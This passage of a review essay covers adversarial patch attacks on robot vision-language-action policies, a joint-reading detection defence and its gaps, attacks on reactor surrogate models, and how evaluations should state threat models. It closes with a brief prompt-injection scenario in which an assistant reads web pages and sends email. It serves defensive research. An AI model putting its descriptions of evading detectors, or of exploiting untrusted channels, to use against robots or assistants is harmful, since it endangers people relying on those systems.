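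3. Calculate the mismatch, √(Σ w_k d_k²), where d_k is the distance from cell k to the nearest marked cell.
4. If the mismatch is within a threshold, let the policy act as usual.
5. Otherwise, use gradients to rank the unmarked cells by their effect on the mismatch. Hide them from the model one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the mismatch falls to the threshold or the number of hidden cells reaches a limit.

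If 98% of the weight is on marked cells and 2% is on a cell five steps away, the mismatch is √(0.02 × 25), or about 0.7. If a patch ten steps away attracts 60% of the weight and the rest stays on the arm, the mismatch is √(0.6 × 100), or about 7.7.

The defence needs no retraining and no examples of attacks. Wang and colleagues set the threshold by putting random-noise patches on clean pictures and keeping false alarms below 5%. For OpenVLA, the check flagged an average of 97.8% of attacked frames and 1.7% of clean ones.

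To test what the joint readings add, they inserted a natural-looking second robot arm into the picture. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random attacked frame as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On OpenVLA, five detectors that use only the picture scored between 0.50 and 0.78 on this "phantom arm", while the joint check scored 0.97. Some picture-only detectors were nearly as good as the joint check against ordinary patches, which tend to look odd. The phantom arm looks normal, and only the joint readings show that it isn't the robot's.

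Wang and colleagues then tested whole tasks, using seven kinds of patch they had optimised only on the Spatial suite. The table shows OpenVLA's success rates, with ranges across the seven kinds of patch.

| Suite | No attack | Patches, no defence | Patches, with defence | Phantom arm, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 78% | 0–6% | 58–69% | 67% |
| Object | 73% | 0–2% | 64–75% | 64% |
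| Goal | 68% | 0–10% | 66–71% | 70% |
| Long | 53% | 0–7% | 42–51% | 40% |

These failures were systemic, since patches made for one suite almost completely defeated the model on the other three. They were also recoverable, because the joint readings and the untouched parts of the picture were enough to restore most of the model's performance. Each figure comes from 100 episodes, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. With no attack, the defence changed success by at most three points. On a second model, π0, the VLA-Hijack patch cut success to between 8% and 40%, and the defence restored it to between 82% and 97%.

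The defence also worked on a real robot arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The check detected the attack in all 20 defended trials. This test covered one patch and one task. CertVLA, the masking defence for robots, proves more about each action it certifies, but the joint check needs no extra runs of the policy to detect an attack.

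### What the joint check takes on trust

The defence treats the joint readings as trusted. Li and colleagues list readings of the robot's own state among the inputs that attackers can exploit, so this trust needs to be justified, for example by wiring that outsiders can't reach. An attacker who controlled both the camera image and the joint readings could make them agree on a false arm position. Comparing the two would then fail to reveal the attack, just as comparing camera and lidar data fails to reveal a phantom that appears in both.

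The check also relies on the camera's calibration. When Wang and colleagues rotated the simulated camera by 3 to 9 degrees, the mismatch rose, with detection scores of 0.85 to 0.98. This makes the check useful for detecting a camera that someone has knocked. But the defence can't distinguish a knocked camera from a patch, so it might hide clean parts of the picture.

The two adaptive attacks tested were both variants of a patch that pushes the robot's movements as far as possible from the correct ones. One variant also tried to preserve the features of the real arm, and the other tried to keep the mismatch low. In both cases, giving more weight to the added goal made the attack less effective, until it did no more harm than a patch of random noise. This supports the idea that these patches work by disrupting the model's representation of where the arm is. However, both tests started from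 the same attack and used only OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, so an adaptive attack with a different starting point might do better.

An attacker could also change how the model recognises an object without altering the arm's features. For example, a patch might make a bowl seem to be elsewhere, and the joint readings contain no information about the bowl. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't cover such attacks. They argue that these attacks need detailed knowledge of the task and so may not transfer well, which would make them less systemic but also harder to recover from.

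Yan and colleagues' arm patch may expose another gap. Step 5 never hides the cells where the robot should be, and a patch on the wrist or gripper lies in those cells. If the patch made the model locate the arm elsewhere, the check could raise an alarm but couldn't remove the patch. Wang and colleagues moved each patch through 50 positions and found that detection still worked close to the robot, but their listed results start one cell outside the marked region.

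### After the patch has gone

Removing a patch doesn't return the robot to the state it would have been in without the attack. Wu and colleagues measured the remaining damage by saving and restoring simulator states. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, on the Long and Goal suites. The 50×50-pixel patch came from an existing method, EDPA, and appeared in both camera views. When it stayed in view throughout, success fell from 91% to 9% on Long and from 94% to 20% on Goal.

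OpenVLA-OFT plans movements in 0.4-second chunks of eight steps. Wu and colleagues removed the patch at the end of a chosen chunk and let the same policy continue with clean pictures for the remaining steps of the episode. They timed the removal from the attack's onset, the point at which the patch began to change the planned movements clearly more than a random patch would, for two chunks in a row.

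The comparison is fair only if a restored simulator continues exactly as the original would have. LIBERO's standard snapshots omit some information this requires, including the gripper's internal command and settings that affect where fixtures appear. These omissions could change the first movement after restoration, or change some pixels by up to 198 of 255 brightness steps. Wu and colleagues saved the missing information and confirmed that replays reproduced the original movements.

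Even with exact restoration, a lower success rate might have an ordinary cause. The patch hides part of the scene, and any error of the same size might push the robot equally far off course, especially if the errors kept pointing the same way. Wu and colleagues therefore ran three controls:

- **Random patch:** a patch of the same size in the same place, with random content.
- **Matched errors:** no patch, but errors in the robot's movements as large as those the attack caused, in a new random direction for each chunk.
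- **Fixed direction:** errors of the same size, in one random direction for the whole episode.

The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot finished its task after the disturbance ended.

| Suite and time of removal | Optimised patch | Fixed direction | Matched errors | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, at onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Long, 2 chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
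| Long, 5 chunks later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |
| Goal, at onset | 96.8% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Goal, 2 chunks later | 75.0% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| Goal, 5 chunks later | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Undisturbed runs succeeded in every episode counted, so the shrinking time limit alone doesn't explain the failures. Five chunks (two seconds) after onset, the recovery rate on Long was 51 percentage points lower with the optimised patch than with the fixed-direction control (95% confidence interval 38 to 62). On Goal it was 46 points lower. The rate was lower on 19 of the 20 tasks and equal on the other. In these tests, optimised patches left robots in states that were harder to recover from. The original OpenVLA, which generates its movements differently, showed the same pattern. Also after two seconds, it recovered in 1 of 33 episodes with the optimised patch and 14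 of 33 with a random patch.

The reason isn't clear. The attack's errors pointed in similar directions from one chunk to the next, but the errors in the fixed-direction control were even more consistent, and the robot usually recovered from them. A random direction may do less harm than the directions an attack produces. Replaying the errors from one attacked episode in another would help show whether those directions are harmful in general or only in the scene that produced them.

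The damage persisted but may not have been permanent. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps. Some of the robots might have finished with more steps.

A defence also has to act quickly. Wu and colleagues retrained the policy to move correctly with a patch in view. They switched to this version one or five chunks after the patch appeared and left the patch in place. On the Long suite, the robot succeeded in 47.4% of episodes with the early switch and 20.5% with the late one, compared with 7.7% for the original policy. On Goal, the figures were 88.1%, 39.3% and 21.4%. Ordinary adversarial training gave similar results, so the delay mattered more than the training method. Each suite had fewer than 30 episodes, but the delay had a large effect in both. The joint check runs on every observation, so it may be able to act before errors build up.

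A failure can also persist when there is no attacker. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated robot for a set number of steps, then released it. The longer the joint stayed locked, the less often the policy finished the task afterwards, even though the robot was working normally again. Wu and colleagues add evidence that an optimised attack does more harm than similar errors that occur without an attack.

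Changes to every pixel may have lasting effects too. Zhang and colleagues studied agents with a "world model", a learned simulation of their surroundings, and a memory that carries over from frame to frame. An attack can put false information in such an agent's memory and leave its body in the wrong place. In some tests, the attacker changed every pixel slightly during the first half of an episode and then stopped. Across 20 simulated tasks, early or frequent attacks were especially harmful, and defences that process the picture gave only limited help against adaptive attacks. However, an episode's total score includes harm done during the attack, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the agent failed to recover.

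### A reactor model with a few false inputs

A change to a few inputs can also affect everything a model predicts. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) tested four surrogate models, which replace slow physics simulations with fast predictions, on a heat exchanger similar to designs for advanced reactors. Each model takes 102 numbers: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat entering at 100 points along the wall. It predicts pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points. The models had errors of only 1.3% to 1.5% on clean data.

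The attacker replaces one to ten inputs with other values from the normal range, and finds effective replacements by trial and error, without gradients. With three inputs changed, the attack shifted the output by more than 30% in 94.5% of test cases for one model, S-DeepONet, and in 13% to 25% of cases for the other three. Random changes to the same number of inputs rarely had this effect. Successful attacks corrupted all four fields, with errors of 53% to 73% in pressure and 15% to 55% in the velocities.

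S-DeepONet was so vulnerable because it processes the heat values in order and condenses them into one set of internal numbers, which it uses to compute all the outputs. The last few heat values have the most influence on the internal numbers, and the attacks clustered on those values.

An attack can corrupt every output without being systemic. Roy and colleagues searched for a new attack for each test case, so their success rates show that the weakness is common but don't show that one attack exploits it everywhere. When they tried successful single-input attacks on a different model, only 2% to 36% worked.

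Some of the measured error may come from the false inputs rather than from flaws in the models. Roy and colleagues measured error as the change from each model's own prediction for the original inputs. This suits a false sensor reading, because the real fluid hasn't changed, but an exact simulation given the same reading would also be wrong. In turbulent flow, pressure loss grows roughly with the square of speed, so if a false reading raises the speed from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second, even a perfect simulation would overstate the pressure loss by about 42%. For three of the four models, every successful single-input attack changed the fluid's speed or temperature. The S-DeepONet results are harder to explain this way, because many of the attacks on that model changed only a few heat values, which should barely alter the flow.

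A defender could probably recover from false heat values. In this benchmark, the heat along the wall follows half a sine wave, so the defender can work out the correct values from the unaltered ones. Altered values are at least 6,285 watts per square metre, according to the range Roy and colleagues give, whereas the true curve falls almost to zero at the end of the wall, where the attacks on S-DeepONet clustered. A defender can't check the fluid's speed and temperature in this way, because they have no neighbouring values. All the successful single-input attacks passed a standard check for unusual outputs. Roy and colleagues suggest combining different models, since attacks transfer poorly between them, and checking inputs against conservation laws. They leave testing these defences to later work.

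### Does scope predict recovery?

Localised attacks leave clean data behind, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that they are recoverable, or that spread-out attacks are systemic. The VLA-Hijack patch covers 5% of the picture, yet it defeats models that it wasn't optimised against. An attacker using PGD can change every pixel, but usually computes a new change for each image, which may do little to the next one.

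The table gives one documented case for each combination of scope and recovery. The two cases with spread-out perturbations come from Nie and colleagues' tests of CSR, which corrects an image by comparing it with a blurred copy.

| Scope | Recovered | Mostly not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Localised | Patches on OpenVLA: 0–10% success without the joint check, 42–75% with it | Patch on OpenVLA-OFT, removed after two seconds: 36% of robots finished the Long tasks, compared with 87–96% in the controls |
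| Spread out | Small changes to every pixel: CLIP's accuracy was 1.0% undefended and 58.1% with CSR | Colour curves: CLIP's accuracy was 2.2% undefended and 3.7% with CSR |

The evidence is weakest for recovery from spread-out changes, since the attacks in that test weren't adaptive. The colour-curve result is also limited, because it shows only that one defence failed. The reason to expect no recovery is stronger when an attacker makes every channel consistent with the same false scene, but it is an argument that no experiment has yet tested well.

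The evidence is stronger for the localised cases. Recovery with the joint check worked on two models and a real robot, although the adaptive tests were narrow. The result for robots that didn't recover was carefully controlled, but it comes from simulations with one type of patch and a time limit.

EDPA, the method behind the patch that left lasting damage, was also one of the seven that the joint check handled. With the check running from the start, OpenVLA succeeded in 45% of Long episodes under an EDPA patch, compared with 53% without an attack. The two studies used different models, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. In both, the attacker could change only a small part of the picture. The defender's chances depended less on the size of that part than on having joint readings the patch couldn't alter and acting before the robot moved too far off course.

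## How an evaluation should state its threat model

The joint check can recover an attacked robot only if the attacker can't alter the joint readings and the check acts before the arm is too far off course. A success rate published without those conditions would mislead anyone whose robot doesn't meet them. Existing guidance recommends that researchers state their conditions, but it is much more specific about the attacker's knowledge and budget than about scope.

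### What existing guidance asks for

Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence. In their checklist, they ask researchers to state it precisely, justify any norm limit, attack the complete defence end to end, and release the code and trained model. They also say that anyone who claims to break a defence must stay within its stated threat model. Suppose researchers claim their defence resists ℓ2 changes of length up to 1.5. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 produces an ℓ2 length of about 5.5. An attack that does this may be useful research, but it doesn't refute the claim.

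The rule is fair, but it requires a precisely stated scope. Two small patches can defeat a defence built for one, and under this rule the claim of robustness to one patch still stands. If the stated scope is only "patches", readers can't tell whether the two-patch attack refutes the claim.

Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers often assume, without saying so, that the attacker can edit the model's input directly. But their checklist doesn't include listing the inputs. They recommend testing general-purpose defences against rotations, common corruptions and random noise. These tests cover more kinds of change to the image, but no additional input channels.

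Guidance on adaptive attacks has a similar gap. Carlini and colleagues argue that a threat model shouldn't restrict how the attacker searches for a damaging change, since few real attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. But the search still stays inside S, the set of permitted changes. A tester could therefore adapt an ℓ∞ attack thoroughly to the CLIP defence CSR and still not try the colour curves that defeat it.

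*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, treats control of the test data as a single capability and doesn't divide it by channel. It also applies in the same way to every kind of data, and counts lidar, radar, infrared and hyperspectral data as images. It therefore assigns the same capability to an attacker who can alter one spectral band and to one who can alter every band and the date.

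Vassilev and colleagues warn that defences designed only for changes to one kind of data are unlikely to be robust. They also say that results from different papers are routinely impossible to compare because the papers make different assumptions.

### A reporting template

Seven entries would fill these gaps. Each one has already made a difference to a published result.

| Entry | What the evaluator states | Why it matters |
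|---|---|---|
| Channels | Every input that can affect the decision, including settings that software uses before the model runs | AlphaDog exploits a transparency layer that 98 of 100 systems discarded |
| Write access | Who can change each channel, and at what stage | Attacking a collimator's rescaled readings can create inputs that no raw signal could produce |
| Budget | A limit for each channel, in units that suit it | A norm can give a one-day change of date a size of 364 |
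| Joint changes | Which channels the attacker can change together, and whether freely or tied | Paint changes 13 bands in fixed proportions, while a file editor can set each one separately |
| Trust | Which channels the attacker can't change, and why | The joint check fails if the attacker controls the joint readings |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model and the defence | CSR's scores come from attacks that ignored its filter and correction |
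| Outcomes | Accuracy, detection, recovery and persistence | Some robots failed their tasks after the patch had gone |

To complete the first entry, an evaluator can work backwards from the decision and list every sensor, file and field that could alter it. The list should include channels the evaluator thinks are safe, because the table should also give the reason for trusting them. That reason should be something another person can check, such as "the scanner signs the header and the software rejects unsigned files", rather than a restatement of the assumption, such as "the attacker is assumed not to change the header".

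An evaluation should state what an attacker can read separately from what they can change. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a secret, such as a random number, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A trusted channel doesn't have to be secret, since an attacker may know every joint angle and still be unable to falsify any of them.

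When an evaluation reports outcomes, a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, and even both together can mislead if attacks are rare. The joint check flagged 97.8% of attacked frames and 1.7% of clean ones. If 1% of frames are attacked, the check raises about 98 true alarms and 168 false ones per 10,000 frames. For defences that can refuse to answer, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how these rates change with the refusal threshold.

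### The template applied to a satellite classifier

One example is a classifier that labels land using 13 spectral bands, a place and a date. The input file's header also contains a scaling factor, which software uses to convert stored numbers into brightness. The table describes two attackers, one who lays painted sheeting on the ground and one who can edit the file.

| Entry | Attacker on the ground | Attacker with the file |
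|---|---|---|
| Channels | 13 bands, place, date, scaling factor | The same |
| Write access | The bands, before the satellite records the scene | All 16 channels, after recording |
| Budget | 4% of the scene, in colours that real paints can produce | 4/255 per value after scaling, and any valid place or date |
| Joint changes | All 13 bands, tied by the paint | Any combination, freely |
| Trust | Place, date and scaling factor, which the satellite operator sets | Nothing in the file, only an archive of earlier images on a separate server |
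| Knowledge | The model, its weights and the defence | The same |
| Outcomes | Accuracy on painted scenes, alarms on painted and clean scenes | The same for edited files, plus recovery using the archive |

The budget applies "after scaling" because an attacker can also change the scaling factor in the header. If the budget applied to the stored numbers, an attacker could leave them unchanged and raise the scaling factor by 10%. A pixel with a brightness of 200/255 would then reach the model at 220/255, a change five times the budget.

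The table's limit of 4/255 also needs a justification, because someone who can rewrite the file can change any value by any amount. The limit might be reasonable if an analyst compares the file with another copy. If nobody does, the attacker can replace the whole picture with a real photograph of a forest, and no classifier could recover the right label. The evaluator should then measure whether the system detects the substitution. A comparison with the archive might reveal that a town has become a forest in a week, but a slower, more plausible change would be harder to spot.

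Each attacker can make changes that the other can't. Paint can change a band by far more than 4/255, while the file editor can push neighbouring bands in opposite directions. The evaluator therefore has to test both attacks.

Sixteen channels can form 65,535 different groups, too many to test one by one. If each channel's budget is the same in every group, the group of all 16 includes every change available to the smaller groups, so it is the most important to test. Testing some smaller groups as well helps to reveal when an attack has missed a damaging change. Training against every combination is even less practical, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may require too many resources as the number of combinations grows.

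Persistence doesn't appear under outcomes because this classifier treats each image separately. It would belong there if the operator added each new image to the archive, since a falsified image could then distort later comparisons.

### Adding up several attacks

An evaluator who has completed the template will usually have several attacks to run. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 inputs under the first attack, 75 under the second and 70 under the third. The average is 75, but the three scores don't determine worst-of-several accuracy, which is the number of inputs the model gets right under all three attacks.

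The model can be right under all three attacks on at most 70 inputs, because the third attack alone causes 30 errors. The attacks cause 20 + 25 + 30 = 75 errors in total. If each error falls on a different input, the model is right under all three attacks on only 25 inputs.

| How the errors overlap | Inputs right under all three attacks |
|---|---|
| The third attack's errors include all the others | 70 |
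| The errors are statistically independent | 42 on average |
| No two errors fall on the same input | 25 |

In general, the lowest possible number of inputs classified correctly under every attack is the sum of the scores from k attacks on n inputs, minus (k − 1) × n, or zero if that is negative. Here it is 225 − 200 = 25. With four attacks and a score of 75 under each, the lower limit is already zero, so the true figure could be anything from 0 to 75. When a paper tests many attacks but publishes only a score for each one, readers can infer almost no lower limit.

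The remedy, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, is to record which inputs fail under each attack and publish worst-of-several accuracy, the share of inputs the model classifies correctly under every attack. They report that accuracy under the strongest single attack is often very close to this figure. That seems likelier when the attacks resemble one another than when one repaints a field and another changes the date.

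So far the attacker has used one attack per input. Combining attacks can cause further errors. Suppose the classifier scores "crops" five points above "forest", and paint and a false date each reduce that lead by three points. Neither change is enough alone, but if their effects add up, the two together put "forest" one point ahead. Then 25 is no longer a lower limit, because any input that survived the separate attacks might fail under a combination, and the possible range becomes 0 to 70.

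A score above 70 under the combined attack would mean that the search had missed some successful attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a defence appears more robust against a strictly stronger attacker, as Laidlaw and Feizi's network did.

An evaluation can also check its attack by varying the perturbation budget. According to Carlini and colleagues, raising the budget should never make an attack less successful, and an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same solid grey, so if the model still beats random guessing, the attack is faulty.

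### What two 2026 benchmarks standardise

The "cost" of an attack can mean the size of the change or the amount of computation needed to find it. Two recent benchmarks each standardise one of these measures, and both omit most perturbation scopes.

Earlier studies of object detectors used different datasets, limits and measures of success, so their results weren't comparable. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of each change by its ℓ2 length and by LPIPS, which uses a trained network's internal features to estimate how different two images look. It also scores location errors separately from class errors, because an attack can make a detector misplace an object, mislabel it, miss it or report one that isn't there.

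In one study, training on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims, such as moving bounding boxes and changing labels, produced more robust object detectors than training on any single attack. The attacks also transferred poorly to detectors built on transformers, a newer network design.

Winter and colleagues classify attacks by whether they are digital or physical and whether they cover the whole image or a patch, but their benchmark includes only digital attacks without patches. Their classification has no category for attacks on a second sensor or on metadata. A detector could do well on this benchmark and still fail against a physical attack, such as an adversarial pattern printed on a shirt.

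In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) standardise computation, which they measure in queries (forward and backward passes through the model). They run a pool of attacks that each search for the smallest change that causes an error, and for every image they keep the smallest change that any attack found. If three attacks find changes of size 0.9, 0.6 and 1.1, the image counts as correct at perturbation budgets below 0.6 and wrong from 0.6 upwards. Across all the images, this gives a curve of accuracy against perturbation budget for each of the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

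Running every attack in full would take too many queries, so the method divides a fixed number of queries among them, repeatedly adding whatever improves the result most per query. The tests used 13 defences that had not been used to choose the attacks. With 4,000 queries under the ℓ2 norm, the chosen attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under ℓ1, they did so on 8 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

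The curves also show that the choice of budget affects which model looks best. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from the standard budget, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models shifted at least two places under ℓ∞. A leaderboard with a single budget doesn't show these changes. Their ranking adds up how far each model falls below the best one at every budget, which avoids choosing a budget but also counts budgets that a particular attacker may never have. A designer who knows the likely budget should use the curve to compare models at that budget.

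Each of these curves assumes that the whole image is in scope, under one norm at a time. The benchmark has no colour curves, no attacks that mix norms and no second channel. The ℓ0 curve comes closest to covering a patch attack, but under ℓ0 the attacker can scatter changes across the picture. A model that resisted every change to 75 values would also resist a 5×5 colour patch, which has 75 values, but a model could fail the ℓ0 test and still resist the patch.

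### Worst-case or realistic attackers?

Evaluators who list many channels must decide how many to test. Carlini and colleagues want them to imagine an attacker who will take as long as necessary to find the best attack. One of their reasons applies even when nobody is attacking, which is that random tests can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, whereas an attacker searching for it might find it quickly.

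Gilmer and colleagues argue that research motivated by security should take its rules from at least one real system. They sort attackers by what the altered input has to preserve:

- **Indistinguishable change.** Nobody can tell the altered input from the original.
- **Preserved content.** A pirated boxing match can be cropped or refilmed, as long as viewers can still follow it.
- **Nothing suspicious.** A disguise has to fool a camera without alarming the guards.
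- **Required content.** A spam message can take any form that still delivers the advertisement.
- **No constraint.** A thief can show a stolen phone anything that might unlock it.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports finding no compelling real case that required an indistinguishable change, the category closest to a small norm budget. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, and a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier.

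Their experiment used the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Changing only the background, which left the digit readable, reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, with a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of real attacks on a commercial detector of phishing websites. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing gradients.

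Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further and argue that most companies don't currently need a robust model. They assume that every attack fools an ordinary model, while a robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on clean ones. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate on clean inputs and 1% of all inputs are attacks. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 95% − (1% × 95%) = 94.05%.

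The result depends heavily on the assumption that an error caused by an attack costs the same as an ordinary one. In the same cost model, the robust model breaks even at about 86% accuracy if the attack error costs ten times as much, and at about 47% if it costs a hundred times as much. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the law.

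Measured accuracies give a more realistic estimate of how common attacks must be before a robust model is the better choice. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison is about six points less accurate than the best ordinary model on clean images, but it keeps about 75% accuracy under attack, where an ordinary model may fall to zero. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. If errors under attack are ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.8%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison from earlier work, in which a different robust model was better only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

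These sums leave out the computation needed for training. Raff and colleagues say that training a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. That seems high for standard adversarial training, since seven steps of PGD per batch multiply the computation by about eight.

The attack rate is harder to estimate. Raff and colleagues assign it by judgement, and consider attacks with full knowledge of the model impractical for an average company. They consider attacks with partial or no knowledge realistic, but cite evidence that partial knowledge cuts success to 33% or less. Success can be much higher when models are closely related, as it was for the VLA-Hijack patch across different versions of OpenVLA.

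A company can estimate its attack rate by checking a random sample of predictions, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If 300 checks find no attacks, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This holds only if the checkers can recognise an attack, and the rate may rise once attackers discover that attacks are profitable.

Raff and colleagues also argue that measures outside the model are often cheaper. A company can require users to register, retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, or add a second check. Criminals once used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition system and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints, or in-person registration with a cryptographic key, would have greatly reduced the risk. For an antivirus program, however, a robust model was one of the few workable defences, because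 anyone could get a copy of the program and study it. Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, so a government's satellite classifier would probably be an exception.

The strongest part of Raff and colleagues' case is that attackers prefer the easiest route. They point out that altering a patient's record takes much less effort than altering a scan to change the diagnosis. But if the model reads the record, the easier attack is still an attack on the model, through a channel that a test of the image alone would miss. Avelar's false headers worked this way. Easy attacks are therefore a reason to list more channels, even if the best defence turns out to be a signature on the file.

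The case for worst-case testing also has a weak premise. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, share Carlini and colleagues' view that robustness to small norm-limited changes is necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary only if the real attacker can make the damaging change. Someone with a file editor usually can, but someone with paint can't change 13 spectral bands independently, so a classifier might fail the ℓ∞ test and still resist every attack made by painting a field.

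Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers, takes a middle position in a separate passage of Gilmer and colleagues' paper. He argues that tests should approximate the conditions in which people will use the model, and that assuming an attacker is always present is usually as unrealistic as assuming one never is. For security, how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters more than the number of errors.

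Another difficulty, raised by Rando and colleagues, is that some threat models are hard to define. With photographs, a budget limits how far an attacker can move from the original image, because turning a cat into a dog and getting the answer "dog" isn't an attack. With a language model, harmful text is harmful whatever the user typed, so there is no original to measure from, and researchers usually let the attacker write anything. Even then, it isn't obvious what should count as a successful attack, since a user can ask a model to repeat a harmful passage and learn nothing new.

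They recommend that a paper say whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. This is their reply to the view that researchers have dropped artificial limits because they are at last studying real attackers. An attack can expose a real danger without being precisely defined. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow, formal problems, because researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving vaguer ones. Gilmer and colleagues had already found that the best solutions to the small-norm problem didn't seem to carry over to other threat models, so a narrow problem needs to resemble the real one in the respects that matter.

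An evaluation can state its scope precisely even when it can't state a precise budget. For example, an assistant that reads web pages and can send email has input channels that include the developer's instructions, the user's message, the web page and tool results. A stranger may be able to write only to the page. The budget entry would then be "any text", but the evaluator could still state who controls each channel, which ones the assistant should trust, and whether it sent an email the user hadn't requested.
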